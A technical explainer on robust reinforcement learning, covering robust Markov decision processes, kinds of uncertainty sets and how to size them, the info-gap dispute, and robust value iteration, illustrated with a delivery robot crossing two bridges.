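# Robust reinforcement learning and its uncertainty sets for rewards, dynamics and observations

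## What robust reinforcement learning asks of a policy

Robust reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent to do well in the worst case over a stated set of possible environments. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, in a simulator or in the world, and learns which of them bring the most reward. What it learns depends on the environment it trained in, which is seldom quite the same as the one it later works in. A designer who wants robustness specifies how far the two may differ, then looks for the behaviour whose worst result across the permitted environments is as good as possible. The mathematics comes mostly from operations research and control engineering, which have long dealt with running real systems on imperfect models.

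### The Markov decision process

Most of this work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential decisions with random outcomes. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describe the standard MDP, which has a finite set of states the agent can be in and a finite set of actions. The transition kernel P gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of reaching each next state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the agent collects a numerical reward r(s, a, s′) on that step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

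A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. It may look only at the current state or at the whole history, and it may choose at random. The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a policy's score is the expected return:

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

The expectation E averages over the randomness in the transition kernel and any randomness in the policy. A discount factor γ near 1 makes the agent far-sighted. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops at each step, after which the agent earns no more reward.

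One can find the best policy for a known kernel by computing the value of each state, which is the expected return from that state onward. The best action is the one with the highest expected sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. If the problem has a last step, one computes the values backwards from that step. An MDP with a known kernel always has an optimal policy that uses neither memory nor randomness, and the same policy is optimal from every starting state.

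### A robot and two bridges

The numbers in this constructed example were chosen to keep the arithmetic short. A delivery robot at a depot can deliver a local parcel for a sure 7, or carry a parcel over two bridges to a distant customer who pays 10. An island lies between the bridges, and the robot may drop the parcel at a shop there for 7.5 instead. Each crossing fails with probability 0.1, and a failed crossing ends the trip with a payment of 0. Rewards are not discounted, which causes no problems here because every trip ends after at most two moves.

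We work backwards from the island, where going on is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and dropping the parcel is worth 7.5, so the robot goes on and the island has a value of 9. At the depot, setting out is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the local parcel is worth 7, so the robot crosses.

### When the model is slightly wrong

An engineer may have got the figure of 0.1 by counting failures in a log, or read it off a simulator. Either way, it belongs to the nominal model, the reference model of the environment around which a robust method allows for errors. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) wrote that practitioners at the time ignored the statistical error in such estimates and computed the optimal policy as if the estimates were true. He warned that this can seriously degrade performance, because the optimal policy is quite sensitive to changes in the transition probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui,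 in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, called estimation errors a limiting factor in applying MDPs to real problems.

The robot shows how this happens. Suppose crossings really fail with probability 0.2.

| Plan | Expected pay if crossings fail with probability 0.1 | Expected pay if they fail with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the local parcel | 7 | 7 |
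| Cross once, drop the parcel on the island | 6.75 | 6 |
| Cross both bridges | 8.1 | 6.4 |

The nominal model predicts an average reward of 8.1 for the long route, but a robot that follows it gets 6.4 on average, less than the 7 it could have had by staying on the bank. The error in the failure probability p counts twice because the route crosses two bridges. The route's average reward is 10(1 − p)², which falls below 7 once p passes roughly 0.163. An engineer could easily underestimate p by this much. If the true failure rate were 0.2 and she had logged twenty crossings, there would be about a one in five chance that she had seen two failures or fewer and so estimated p at 0.1 or lower.

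Optimisation makes the problem worse because it favours plans whose value is overestimated. If the log happens to contain too few failures, the estimated failure rate will be too low. This raises the apparent value of crossing but leaves the local parcel at 7, so the robot is more likely to set out.

### The worst-case objective

A robust method replaces the single kernel by an uncertainty set, the stated collection of kernels the policy must withstand. Call it U. The designer then solves

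max over policies π of [ min over kernels P in U of R(π, P) ]

The inner minimum is the policy's worst-case return, and the outer maximum picks the policy for which that return is highest. An MDP with this objective is called a robust MDP. Researchers often describe the problem as a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an adversary, having seen it, picks the kernel in U that gives the policy its lowest return. The adversary is only a way to describe the minimum, and the formulation doesn't assume that the real environment is hostile.

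Suppose U contains only two kernels, one with a failure probability of 0.1 at both bridges and one with 0.2 at both. The worst-case returns of the three plans are then 7, 6 and 6.4, so the robust choice is the local parcel. If the nominal model is correct, the robot gives up a return of 1.1 per trip in exchange for protection against the worst case. The literature calls a policy conservative when this loss is large.

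In exchange, the designer gets a guarantee that the policy's expected return is at least the worst-case figure if the real kernel lies in U. This follows from the definition of a minimum. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), a research paper that shares its title with the lecture notes, uses a record of past transitions to construct a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability 1 − β. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case performance over that region. The guarantee therefore holds with probability at least 1 − β, provided that the statistical assumptions used to construct the region hold.

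The "worst case" is a minimum over kernels, and the return within each kernel is still an average. If the designer had allowed only failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.15, crossing both bridges would have a worst-case return of 7.225, and the robust robot would set out. Under the worse of the two kernels, it would then come home with nothing on about 28% of its trips. A designer who cannot tolerate that has to change the objective or the rewards, because enlarging the uncertainty set addresses uncertainty about the kernel rather than chance outcomes under a given kernel.

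The best policy under the max-min objective may also need memory and randomisation, neither of which is needed in a fully known MDP. Grand-Clément gives an example with a start state and two actions. Under one kernel the first action always leads to a good state worth 1 and the second to a bad state worth 0; under the other kernel the actions are swapped. The agent then returns to the start and chooses again. A policy tuned to one kernel earns nothing under the other. The best policy without memory tosses a coin at every visit. A policy with memory can toss the coin once, observe where the action led, and choose correctly from then on. At a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case return is about 2.4 without memory and about 4.3 with it, while an agent that knew the kernel from the outset would get 4.7. The delivery robot gains nothing from memory, because it makes a single trip and would go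 on from the island under both of its kernels.

Kernels are one of four places where a designer can allow for error.

- **Dynamics.** The transition probabilities differ from the nominal ones, as when a bridge fails more often than the log suggests.
- **Rewards.** The far customer pays 8 where the model has 10.
- **Observations.** The bridges behave as expected, but the robot's sensors report the island when it is still at the depot, and the policy acts on the wrong state.
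- **Actions.** The policy chooses to stop on the island and the motors carry the robot onto the second bridge.

The cases differ only in what the designer minimises over. Most of the theory concerns the dynamics. Grand-Clément says errors in the rewards are somewhat easier to handle, at least for the main results.

### Where the idea came from

The rule of judging a choice by its worst outcome is older than reinforcement learning. The statistician Abraham Wald built a theory of decisions around it, and the rule appears in the title of his paper *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (Wald, 1945). "Risk" here means expected loss, so minimising the maximum risk is the max-min rule with the sign reversed. Commentators have disagreed about how much Wald owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games. His later book, *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950), covers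 both minimax solutions and Bayes solutions, which minimise an average risk.

*Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973) introduced both approaches to MDPs. It gave a game-theoretic formulation, with algorithms for the max-min case and its optimistic counterpart, and a Bayesian formulation. The Bayesian approach assigns probabilities to the kernels themselves, which can reverse the max-min decision. Suppose the robot's designer assigns probability q to the kernel with failure probability 0.2. Crossing is then worth 8.1 − 1.7q, which exceeds 7 when q is below about 0.65. A Bayesian who thought the good and bad kernels equally likely would therefore send the robot across, whereas the max-min rule keeps it at home however unlikely the bad kernel is, as long as that kernel is in the set. Nilim and El Ghaoui objected that the Bayesian approach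 requires perfect knowledge of the prior distribution over transition matrices, which is hard to obtain in practice. The objection has force, but deciding which kernels to include in the max-min set is also hard.

That question went largely unanswered for about thirty years. Iyengar complained that Satia and Lave, and two later groups, had confined the transition matrix to a region fixed in advance without discussing how to construct it. He added that their robust problems took at least ten times as much work to solve as ordinary ones. Iyengar at Columbia, and Nilim and El Ghaoui at Berkeley, removed much of the difficulty at about the same time. Both built their sets from statistical confidence regions and showed that the worst-case policy then takes only modestly more computation than the nominal one. Iyengar credited the other two with reaching the computational results first, but claimed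 the justification of the backward calculation as his own. That justification rests on rectangularity, the condition that the adversary's choice at one state and action must not restrict its choices elsewhere. The journal version, Iyengar (2005), and the full paper by Nilim and El Ghaoui appeared in the same year and are the usual starting point for the modern theory.

The name "robust reinforcement learning" comes from a different line of work. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2001 conference paper, Morimoto and Doya borrowed from H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering that designs controllers to stay stable despite modelling errors. They reasoned that a modelling error affects the controller like an outside disturbance, which can be strongly correlated and is therefore poorly represented by ordinary Gaussian noise. Their method trains an actor to control the system while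 a second learner, the disturber, tries to apply the most damaging disturbance. The disturbance has no hard limit, but the actor's reward grows with its square, which penalizes the disturber for large disturbances. The designer chooses a coefficient that sets the size of this penalty, and if it is too small, no solution exists.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that the controller must swing up and hold upright. Both the robust controller and a standard one learned on a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01. The standard controller needed fewer swings on that pendulum. When the weight was raised to 3 kg and the friction to 0.3, the robust controller still got the pendulum up, but the standard one could not. As with the bridges, the robust controller lost some performance under the training conditions and kept a good deal when the conditions shifted. One task with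 one altered setting is too little to show how far this protection reaches. A longer journal version followed in 2005.

### Risk, uncertainty and the closed world

The max-min rule ignores how likely each kernel is, and a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 helps explain why somemight want that. Knight used "risk" for chances that can be measured and reserved "uncertainty" for those that cannot. In a passage quoted by Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, he held that the measurable kind is so different "that it is not in effect an uncertainty at all". Milton Friedman thought the distinction invalid because we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Iyengar, following decision analysis, instead uses "uncertainty" for known probabilities and "ambiguity" for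 unknown ones, which is why many papers use the term "ambiguity set" where others use "uncertainty set".

An MDP with a known kernel is a case of risk. A robust MDP goes somewhat beyond risk, because the designer assigns no weights to the members of the uncertainty set. She must still specify the members, and in a standard robust MDP they all share the same states and actions. Strong wind that raises the failure probability from 0.1 to 0.2 changes a number in the robot's table. Other changes are qualitative, meaning that they add or remove a kind of thing. If a ferry starts to run, it adds an action for which the table has no row. If a second robot begins using the bridges and reacts to the first, its position and intentions appear in none of the listed states. A closed world is a setting in which someone has listed all the possible states, actions and kinds of variation in advance.

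Knight's term now covers both outcomes to which nobody can attach a probability and outcomes that nobody has thought of, and Lehman and colleagues use it in both senses. An uncertainty set directly addresses the first kind. It can cover an outcome of the second kind only if the designer later thinks of it and adds it to the set.

In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues claimed that nearly all robust methods rest on quantitative assumptions about how rewards or dynamics might change, or about what noise might enter the observations and actions. They granted that such methods are effective in closed worlds, but argued that the challenge in open worlds has more to do with qualitative change.

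## Choosing a set of possible transition probabilities

The worst-case guarantee covers only the kernels that the designer puts in the uncertainty set. For a bridge with two outcomes, the designer chooses a range of failure probabilities. When a move can end in many states, the designer can describe the set in several ways, which differ in how much the designer must know beforehand and in which next states the adversary may use.

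### Scenarios, parameter ranges and intervals

The simplest uncertainty set is a finite list of kernels, like the earlier pair in which both bridges fail with probability 0.1 or both with probability 0.2. Each kernel can represent a condition an expert would recognise, such as calm or windy weather. A list gives no general guarantee for kernels that lie between or beyond its entries. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) covers those in between by including weighted averages of the listed kernels. In a warehouse model with one kernel for each pattern of demand, the set is larger the more those kernels differ, so nobody has to choose a radius. However, averaging can't make a next state possible if every listed kernel rules it out.

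An engineer who knows the physics can instead give ranges for quantities such as mass, friction or wind speed, and compute a kernel from each combination of values. Suppose the robot's failure probability is 0.05 + 0.01w, where w is the wind speed in metres per second. A range of 5 to 15 for w then gives failure probabilities from 0.1 to 0.2. Because the wind speed is the same on both bridges, the set excludes kernels in which one bridge is calm and the other stormy. It also excludes the effect of a loose plank on one bridge, which no change in wind speed can reproduce. Training in simulators usually uses ranges like these.

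Without such equations, the designer can set a lower and an upper limit on each transition probability and allow every distribution within those limits. Suppose a crossing can end on the island (0.80 to 0.95), in the river (0.02 to 0.12) or back at the depot (0 to 0.10). The adversary starts from the lower limits, which add up to 0.82, and assigns the remaining 0.18 to the worst outcomes first. It adds 0.10 to the river, reaching the upper limit there, and 0.08 to the depot. Intervals are easy to read, but the designer has to supply two numbers for every transition, and an upper limit of 0 rules out a next state.

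### Balls around the nominal model

A more common choice in the theory is a ball, which contains every kernel within a chosen distance of the nominal one. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, write the set for each state and action as

{ p : D(p, p̂) ≤ ρ }

Here p̂ is the nominal distribution over next states, p is a candidate distribution, D measures how far apart they are, and ρ is the radius. Applying the limit separately to each state and action makes the set rectangular. Dam and colleagues use such sets in tree search, a planning method that simulates many sequences of moves, and use a separate radius for the rewards. They prove that the robust version converges at the same rate as ordinary tree search. They name total variation, Kullback-Leibler, chi-squared and Wasserstein as options for D.

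**Total variation** is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, p̂) = ½ Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)|

The total variation distance is the amount of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Raising the robot's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.2 moves 0.1 of probability, so the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Many papers use the L1 distance, which omits the ½ and gives 0.2 for the same change.

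The adversary may move this probability to any state on the list, even one that the nominal model gives probability zero. This can protect against an event missing from the log, but it can also produce absurd kernels. Suppose the robot's model of the town includes a state, with value −100, in which a train hits it at a level crossing far from either bridge. A total variation radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move the robot from the first bridge to that state with probability 0.1, which lowers the value of setting out by more than 10.

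**Kullback-Leibler divergence** weights the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(p, p̂) = Σ p(s′) ln( p(s′) / p̂(s′) )

For the same change in the failure probability, it is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.044.

**Chi-squared divergence** divides each squared difference by the nominal probability:

χ²(p, p̂) = Σ ( p(s′) − p̂(s′) )² / p̂(s′)

The change from 0.1 to 0.2 now comes to 0.01/0.1 + 0.01/0.9, or about 0.111.

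Both divergences become infinite if p gives some probability to a next state where p̂ gives none, so no distribution in a ball of finite radius gives the train any probability. Dividing by p̂ also limits how much the probability of a rare outcome can rise. Raising the failure probability from 0.001 to 0.101 gives the same total variation distance as raising it from 0.4 to 0.5, but the chi-squared distances are about 10 and 0.04.

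This is dangerous when the nominal model is estimated directly from a short log. A bridge that fails one time in ten has about a 12% chance of not failing in twenty crossings. The estimated failure probability is then 0, and a Kullback-Leibler or chi-squared ball of any radius contains only the kernel in which the bridge never fails. A designer can avoid this by using a prior that gives every listed next state some probability. With a uniform prior, twenty crossings without a failure give an estimate of 1/22, or about 0.045. Reversing the arguments of the Kullback-Leibler divergence also helps, because Σ p̂(s′) ln( p̂(s′) / p(s′) ) stays finite when p gives some probability to an outcome that has none under p̂. Sets that contain every kernel under which the logged data are sufficiently likely take this reversed form.

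**Wasserstein distance** takes into account how far the probability has to travel:

W(p, p̂) = min Σ m(x, y) d(x, y)

Here m(x, y) is the probability moved from state x to state y, d(x, y) is the distance between those states, which the designer has to supply, and the minimum is over all ways of turning p̂ into p. If a robot that falls in the river ends up 30 metres from its landing point on the island, raising the failure probability from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a minimum of 0.1 × 30 = 3 metres. If the failure probability instead stayed at 0.1 but every successful crossing ended 2 metres to one side of the usual spot, the minimum would be 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 metres.

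A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 2 metres therefore excludes the higher failure rate but contains the sideways landing, even if the nominal model gives that spot probability zero. Total variation ranks the two changes in the opposite order, with 0.9 for the landing and 0.1 for the failure rate. Wasserstein balls suit errors in position or speed, where small displacements matter little. They are harder to justify for states such as "delivered" and "broken", which have no obvious distance between them. All four balls contain only distributions over the states in the model, so a larger radius can't add a state the designer left out.

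### Setting the radius from data

Suppose an engineer has logged n crossings of a bridge and observed a failure rate p̂. If the crossings are independent and share one true failure probability p, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

Pr( |p − p̂| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives a radius that holds with at least 95% confidence:

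t = √( ln(40) / (2n) )

With two outcomes, t is the total variation radius, and the L1 radius is twice as large. The table assumes an observed failure rate of 0.1.

| Logged crossings of the bridge | Total variation radius | Highest failure probability in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.304 | about 0.40 |
| 185 | 0.100 | about 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | about 0.143 |

Halving the radius takes four times as much data. The calculation covers only one bridge. To have 95% confidence in the limits for both bridges at once, the engineer can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each, and then needs about 220 crossings of each bridge to keep the upper limit at 0.20.

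Larger models need far more. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the standard L1 radius for a model with S states and A actions:

√( (2/n) ln( S·A·2^S / δ ) )

Here n is the number of observations of each state-action pair, and δ is the permitted chance of error anywhere in the model. The factor S·A allows for an error at any state-action pair, and 2^S allows for the many ways a distribution over S next states can be wrong. With 50 states and 5 actions, an L1 radius of 0.2 at 95% confidence requires about 2,160 observations of each pair, compared with 185 for the single bridge. That is about 540,000 observations across all 250 pairs.

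These formulas account only for sampling error. A thousand crossings logged in summer give a good estimate of the summer failure rate, but ice in January may push the real rate outside the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* notes that the radius of a ball depends on whether the designer is guarding against estimation error or a model that no longer fits at deployment. More data of the same kind shrink the radius for estimation error towards zero. To allow for later changes, the designer needs other evidence, such as failure rates from past winters, or must rely on judgement.

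The uncertainty can be limited to part of the transition model. In *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026), the ball contains distributions of the random disturbance that drives the system, and the rest of the model stays fixed. The paper proves performance guarantees for the resulting policies. For the robot, the disturbance might be the wind, with known equations linking a gust to a fall. This can exclude absurd cases such as the distant train, if the equations are right.

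### When the set is too large

With twenty logged crossings, the worst-case return of the long route is about 3.6, less than half the nominal 8.1. Some of that loss reflects real uncertainty, but some arises because Hoeffding's inequality is loose for failure probabilities near 0.1. The inequality has to hold for every failure probability, including 0.5, where the observed rate varies most from one log to another. With 185 crossings, it allows failure probabilities up to 0.20, while a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior and the same log gives a 95% range that ends near 0.15. The long route is worth taking only if the failure probability is below about 0.163, so the choice of method could determine whether the robot sets out.

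Petrik and Russell construct Bayesian credible sets on this principle. They update a prior over kernels with the data and draw sample kernels from the posterior. They then centre the set on the posterior mean and choose the smallest radius at which it contains enough of the samples. The set depends on the prior. In their tests, credible sets improved only slightly on Hoeffding sets for RiverSwim, a standard problem about swimming against a current, where the prior carried little information. The improvement was much larger on an inventory problem with an informative prior.

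Petrik and Russell argue that even a credible set is larger than it needs to be. A set that contains the true kernel gives a valid lower bound for every policy and every possible assignment of values to the next states. But the designer will deploy only one policy, with one assignment of values. For those values, the bound is valid as long as the lowest expected value over the set is no higher than the expected value under the true distribution, even if the set doesn't contain that distribution.

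The values and the set depend on each other, so the RSVF algorithm starts with a guess at the values and builds a small set that is safe for them. It then solves the robust MDP, puts the new values in a list with the initial guess, enlarges the set to be safe for the whole list, and repeats until the set is safe for the latest solution. The procedure may never stop by itself, in which case it can fall back on credible sets.

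They tested the methods on a single move to one of five states, worth 1 to 5, using 200 simulated datasets for each sample size. At 95% confidence, a lower bound should be too high about 5% of the time. RSVF reached this rate, but the Hoeffding and credible sets never gave a bound that was too high, so they were needlessly cautious. On RiverSwim and a model of population growth, RSVF gave tighter bounds than the others, but its bounds were never too high, so it was also more cautious than necessary.

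Another remedy is to judge a policy by its returns across several kernels instead of only the worst one. Suppose the robot's engineer considers ten failure probabilities equally likely: 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.25. The long route's average return over all ten is 7.79, and its worst-case return is 5.63. She could instead use the return that the route achieves in at least 80% of the models, which is 7.40, or its average return in the worst 20%, which is 6.26. If the worst failure probability were 0.9 instead of 0.25, the 80% figure would stay the same but the average over the worst 20% would fall sharply, so that average is more suitable for someone who cares how bad the bad cases are. Both measures need probabilities for the models, which the max-min rule was meant to avoid.

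Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the percentile, also called the value at risk. Finding the policy with the best percentile return is NP-hard, so their algorithm takes a percentile at each step instead. For every state and action, it computes the one-step value under each sampled kernel and keeps the value that the chosen fraction of kernels meets or exceeds. This gives a lower bound on the percentile return without explicitly building an uncertainty set.

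They illustrate the gain with an example in which an agent moves to one of three states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior mean gives these states probabilities of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. At 80% confidence, the credible set has an L1 radius of 0.277, and the worst distribution in it gives the third state a probability of 0.18, for a return of 0.025. Lobo and colleagues report a percentile return of 0.17. An exact calculation from their posterior gives about 0.15, which is still about six times the credible set's return.

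The gap grows with the number of next states, because a credible set must contain a whole vector of probabilities, while the percentile concerns a single number. Lobo and colleagues prove that with plenty of data, a credible set is wider in at least one direction than the set their method implies. At 95% confidence, their formula makes it about 1.2 times as wide in that direction for two states and about 5 times as wide for fifty. The robot would therefore gain little from their method on its bridges, though the gain could be large in a model with many states.

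Their experiments covered RiverSwim with 5 states, an inventory problem with 30 and a pest-control problem with 50. They trained policies on transition probabilities sampled from the posterior and tested them on other samples from it. The table shows the return that each method achieved in 95% of the test models. In the weighted credible set, errors at some next states count more toward the radius than errors at others. Soft-robust methods weight the models by a distribution instead of considering only the worst one.

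| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile at each step | 68.5 | 458.0 | −4,577 |
| Credible set, weighted L1 | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,408 |
| Credible set, plain L1 | 67.3 | 369.7 | −6,013 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 460.6 | −6,933 |
| Hoeffding set | 51.5 | 0 | −9,127 |

The Hoeffding set did badly on every problem and lost the entire return on the inventory problem. The percentile method beat the weighted credible set by more than the reported error margins only on pest control. Since the test models came from the same posterior as the training models, the experiment measures how well each method uses a correct posterior, but not how it performs when the posterior is wrong.

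A designer can also update the set as data arrive. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019) update a posterior in every episode and re-centre the set on its mean. They keep the radius fixed, because optimising it again each time would take too much computation, so the set moves without shrinking. They tested this on a small problem where one action always gives a reward of 0.14 and three others give either 1 or 0. During the run, they changed the probability of getting 1 from 0.001 to 0.8, then to 0.1 and finally to 0.9. A robust agent with a fixed set covering all these cases would always choose the 0.14. The updating agent was less cautious, and it collected more reward than an agent that explored without allowing for adversarial changes.

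For larger problems, Derman and colleagues used neural networks and kept the set fixed. They added a bonus for trying actions whose worst-case value was still uncertain. In one test, a rover had to cross a 10 × 10 grid, and any step towards the goal could end the trip in failure. The nominal failure probability was 0.005, but the uncertainty set contained 15 probabilities drawn from the whole range between 0 and 1. The ordinary robust agent never reached the goal, even at 0.005, because it avoided moving towards it. The agent with the bonus reached the goal at both 0.005 and 0.2. This difference reflects the choice of set as much as the algorithm, since the set probably included near-certain failure, which would stop almost any worst-case planner from moving towards the goal. In a second test, the agents learned to balance a pole on a cart, and the experimenters lengthened the pole from 0.75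 to 1.25 during training. Only the agent with the bonus recovered its full reward.

More recent work tries to learn the radius. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a set of scenarios and a Wasserstein radius that depends on current conditions. On a portfolio problem, its sets usually contained the actual outcome, with a smaller average radius than a fixed-radius method needed. The method performed much better than methods that ignored uncertainty or used only historical data, and was competitive with a strong fixed-radius method. This test did not involve an MDP, where an error in one state's radius also affects the values of earlier states.

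### The info-gap dispute

All the methods for choosing a radius assume that the designer can say something about how wrong the nominal model may be. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap decision theory for cases in which she cannot. The theory uses a family of nested sets U(α, ũ) that grow around a best estimate ũ as the radius α increases. The designer states the lowest return she can accept, R_c, and computes for each decision d

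α̂(d, R_c) = the largest α for which R(d, u) ≥ R_c for every u in U(α, ũ)

She then picks the decision with the largest α̂, which is the one that tolerates the greatest error in the estimate.

The info-gap choice can differ from the max-min choice. If the robot's owner needs an average of 7.5 per trip to stay in business, the local parcel will always miss that target because it earns only 7. Crossing both bridges meets the target as long as the failure probability stays below about 0.134, so the estimate of 0.1 can be too low by about 0.034. An info-gap designer would therefore send the robot across, while a max-min designer who allows failure probabilities up to 0.2 would choose the local parcel.

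Moshe Sniedovich disputes the claim that info-gap decision theory can handle severe uncertainty. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010), he argues that the method is a simple case of Wald's max-min rule and equivalent to a "radius of stability", a known measure of how far a quantity can move from a given value before a system fails. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), he calls such a measure unsuitable when the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities is vast and nobody can say which are likely.

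Suppose an unknown quantity lies anywhere between 0 and 100, with a best estimate of 20. Plan A works only between 10 and 30, while plan B works everywhere except between 25 and 26. Plan A works as long as the estimate is off by less than 10, but plan B can fail if it is off by just over 5. Plan A therefore ranks higher under info-gap theory, even though plan B works over 99% of the range. This ranking is strange if the estimate of 20 is little more than a guess.

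Ben-Haim (2010) answered several versions of this objection. He denies that the analysis is local, because the nested sets usually grow without limit. He also denies that it assumes the estimate is correct, since it measures how wrong the estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable. A max-min designer needs to know the radius in advance, whereas an info-gap designer needs only the lowest acceptable return. He grants that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a max-min choice with a suitable radius, but says that real decision makers can't adjust their beliefs about the radius to get the answer they want. He also cites "proxy theorems", which show that under certain conditions a change in the decision that increases α̂ also increases the probability of an acceptable result.

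The appeal to unlimited sets doesn't meet the objection, because α̂ depends only on the failure nearest the estimate, and whatever happens farther away doesn't affect the ranking. Sniedovich made a similar point against another defender in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), writing that the model doesn't account for how severe the uncertainty is. The proxy theorems are a better defence, but they hold only under conditions that link robustness to probability. For plans A and B, the designer would need some reason to think that values near 20 are more likely than values near 80. Ben-Haim's question is still useful for a designer who has a fairly good estimate and a firm minimum return.

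The objection applies to balls around a nominal kernel to the extent that the centre is a guess. When the engineer derives the radius from 185 crossings, Hoeffding's inequality links distance to probability, which the info-gap model does not do. Sniedovich's criticism is then weak, provided that future crossings resemble the logged ones. It is much stronger against a ball whose centre is an untested simulator and whose radius is a round number. The worst-case guarantee still holds inside such a ball, but nobody has given a reason to expect the real kernel to be there. Enlarging the ball until it covers every plausible kernel resolves the objection but makes the policy very cautious. A list of scenarios or a wide range for a physical parameter may then be better, because neither needs a centre and both can include distant possibilities without including everything in between.

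## Computing the policy with the best worst case

An uncertainty set can contain infinitely many kernels, and which one is worst may depend on the policy. But for one family of sets, finding the best policy is only a little harder than in an ordinary MDP. The designer works backwards as before, but takes a minimum over the permitted distributions at every step.

### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the value v(s) of a state under the best policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

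v(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ·v(s′) ]

The sum runs over the next states s′.

Now suppose the designer has only a set U(s, a) of permitted distributions over next states for each state and action, and the adversary may choose from each of these sets freely. At the last decision, an action's worst-case worth is the lowest expected reward over the distributions in U(s, a), and the agent takes the action for which this is highest. One step earlier, the adversary's choice doesn't restrict its later ones. It can therefore make every later value as low as possible and also pick the distribution that favours the worst next states. Repeating this argument gives the robust Bellman equation:

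v(s) = max over a of { min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ·v(s′) ] }

If the process has no last step, the unknown values appear on both sides of the equation. Robust value iteration finds them by repeated substitution. It starts from any guess, such as zero for every state, computes the right-hand side for all states, and uses the results as the next guess. Each pass is called a sweep.

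This converges because each sweep multiplies the largest gap between two guesses by γ or less, a property called contraction. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d at any state. For one action and one distribution, the sum weights the next-state values by probabilities that add up to 1, so the two results differ by at most γd. Taking the minimum over distributions can't widen this gap, because if no number in a list changes by more than γd, neither does the smallest. The same holds for the maximum over actions.

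The equation therefore has exactly one solution, v\*, and the error after t sweeps is at most γᵗ times the initial error. With γ = 0.9 and an initial error of 10, 44 sweeps bring the error below 0.1. The designer doesn't know v\*, but she can bound the error by how much a sweep changes the values. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* show that if a sweep changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ), the values are within ε of v\*. The policy that picks the best action for those values has a worst-case return within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best possible. At γ = 0.9 this is 18ε, so a designer who can tolerate a loss of 0.1 needs values accurate to about 0.006.

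Robust policy iteration, an alternative to value iteration, computes the worst-case values of the current policy, improves the policy at every state, and repeats. Computing those values means solving another MDP, in which the adversary's actions are the permitted distributions, so each round takes much more work than a sweep of value iteration.

### The adversary's step in a total variation ball

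Every sweep has to solve the inner minimisation for each state and action. For a total variation ball, this takes little more than sorting the next states by z(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ·v(s′), the value of landing in s′. If the adversary moves an amount m of probability from state x to state y, the expected value of z changes by m·[z(y) − z(x)]. The adversary therefore does the most damage by moving probability from the next state with the highest z to the one with the lowest.

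The adversary therefore moves probability from the best next state to the worst until it has moved the full radius ρ. If the best state runs out of probability first, the adversary continues with the second best, and so on.

Suppose an action can lead to four states worth 9, 8, 7 and 0, with nominal probabilities of 0.06, 0.50, 0.34 and 0.10. The expected worth is 6.92. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary moves all 0.06 of the probability from the state worth 9, and another 0.04 from the state worth 8, to the state worth 0. The expected worth falls to 6.06.

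*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Wang and Zou, 2021) makes the step simpler still by using a contamination set, in which the next state follows the nominal distribution with probability 1 − R and an arbitrary distribution with probability R. The worst case is (1 − R) times the nominal expected worth plus R times the lowest worth. With R = 0.1, the example gives 6.23, which is higher than 6.06 because the adversary has to take a tenth of every state's probability instead of taking it only from the best states.

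Wang and Zou point out that the contamination set lies inside the total variation ball of radius R, so the ball can never give a higher worst-case value. They call the ball less conservative, but it is at least as conservative as the contamination set.

### What the robot does

On a bridge, a radius of 0.1 allows a failure probability of up to 0.2. On the island, going on is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 in the worst case, more than the 7.5 for dropping the parcel, so the robot would go on. At the depot, crossing is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 in the worst case, less than the 7 for the local parcel, so the robot stays on its own bank.

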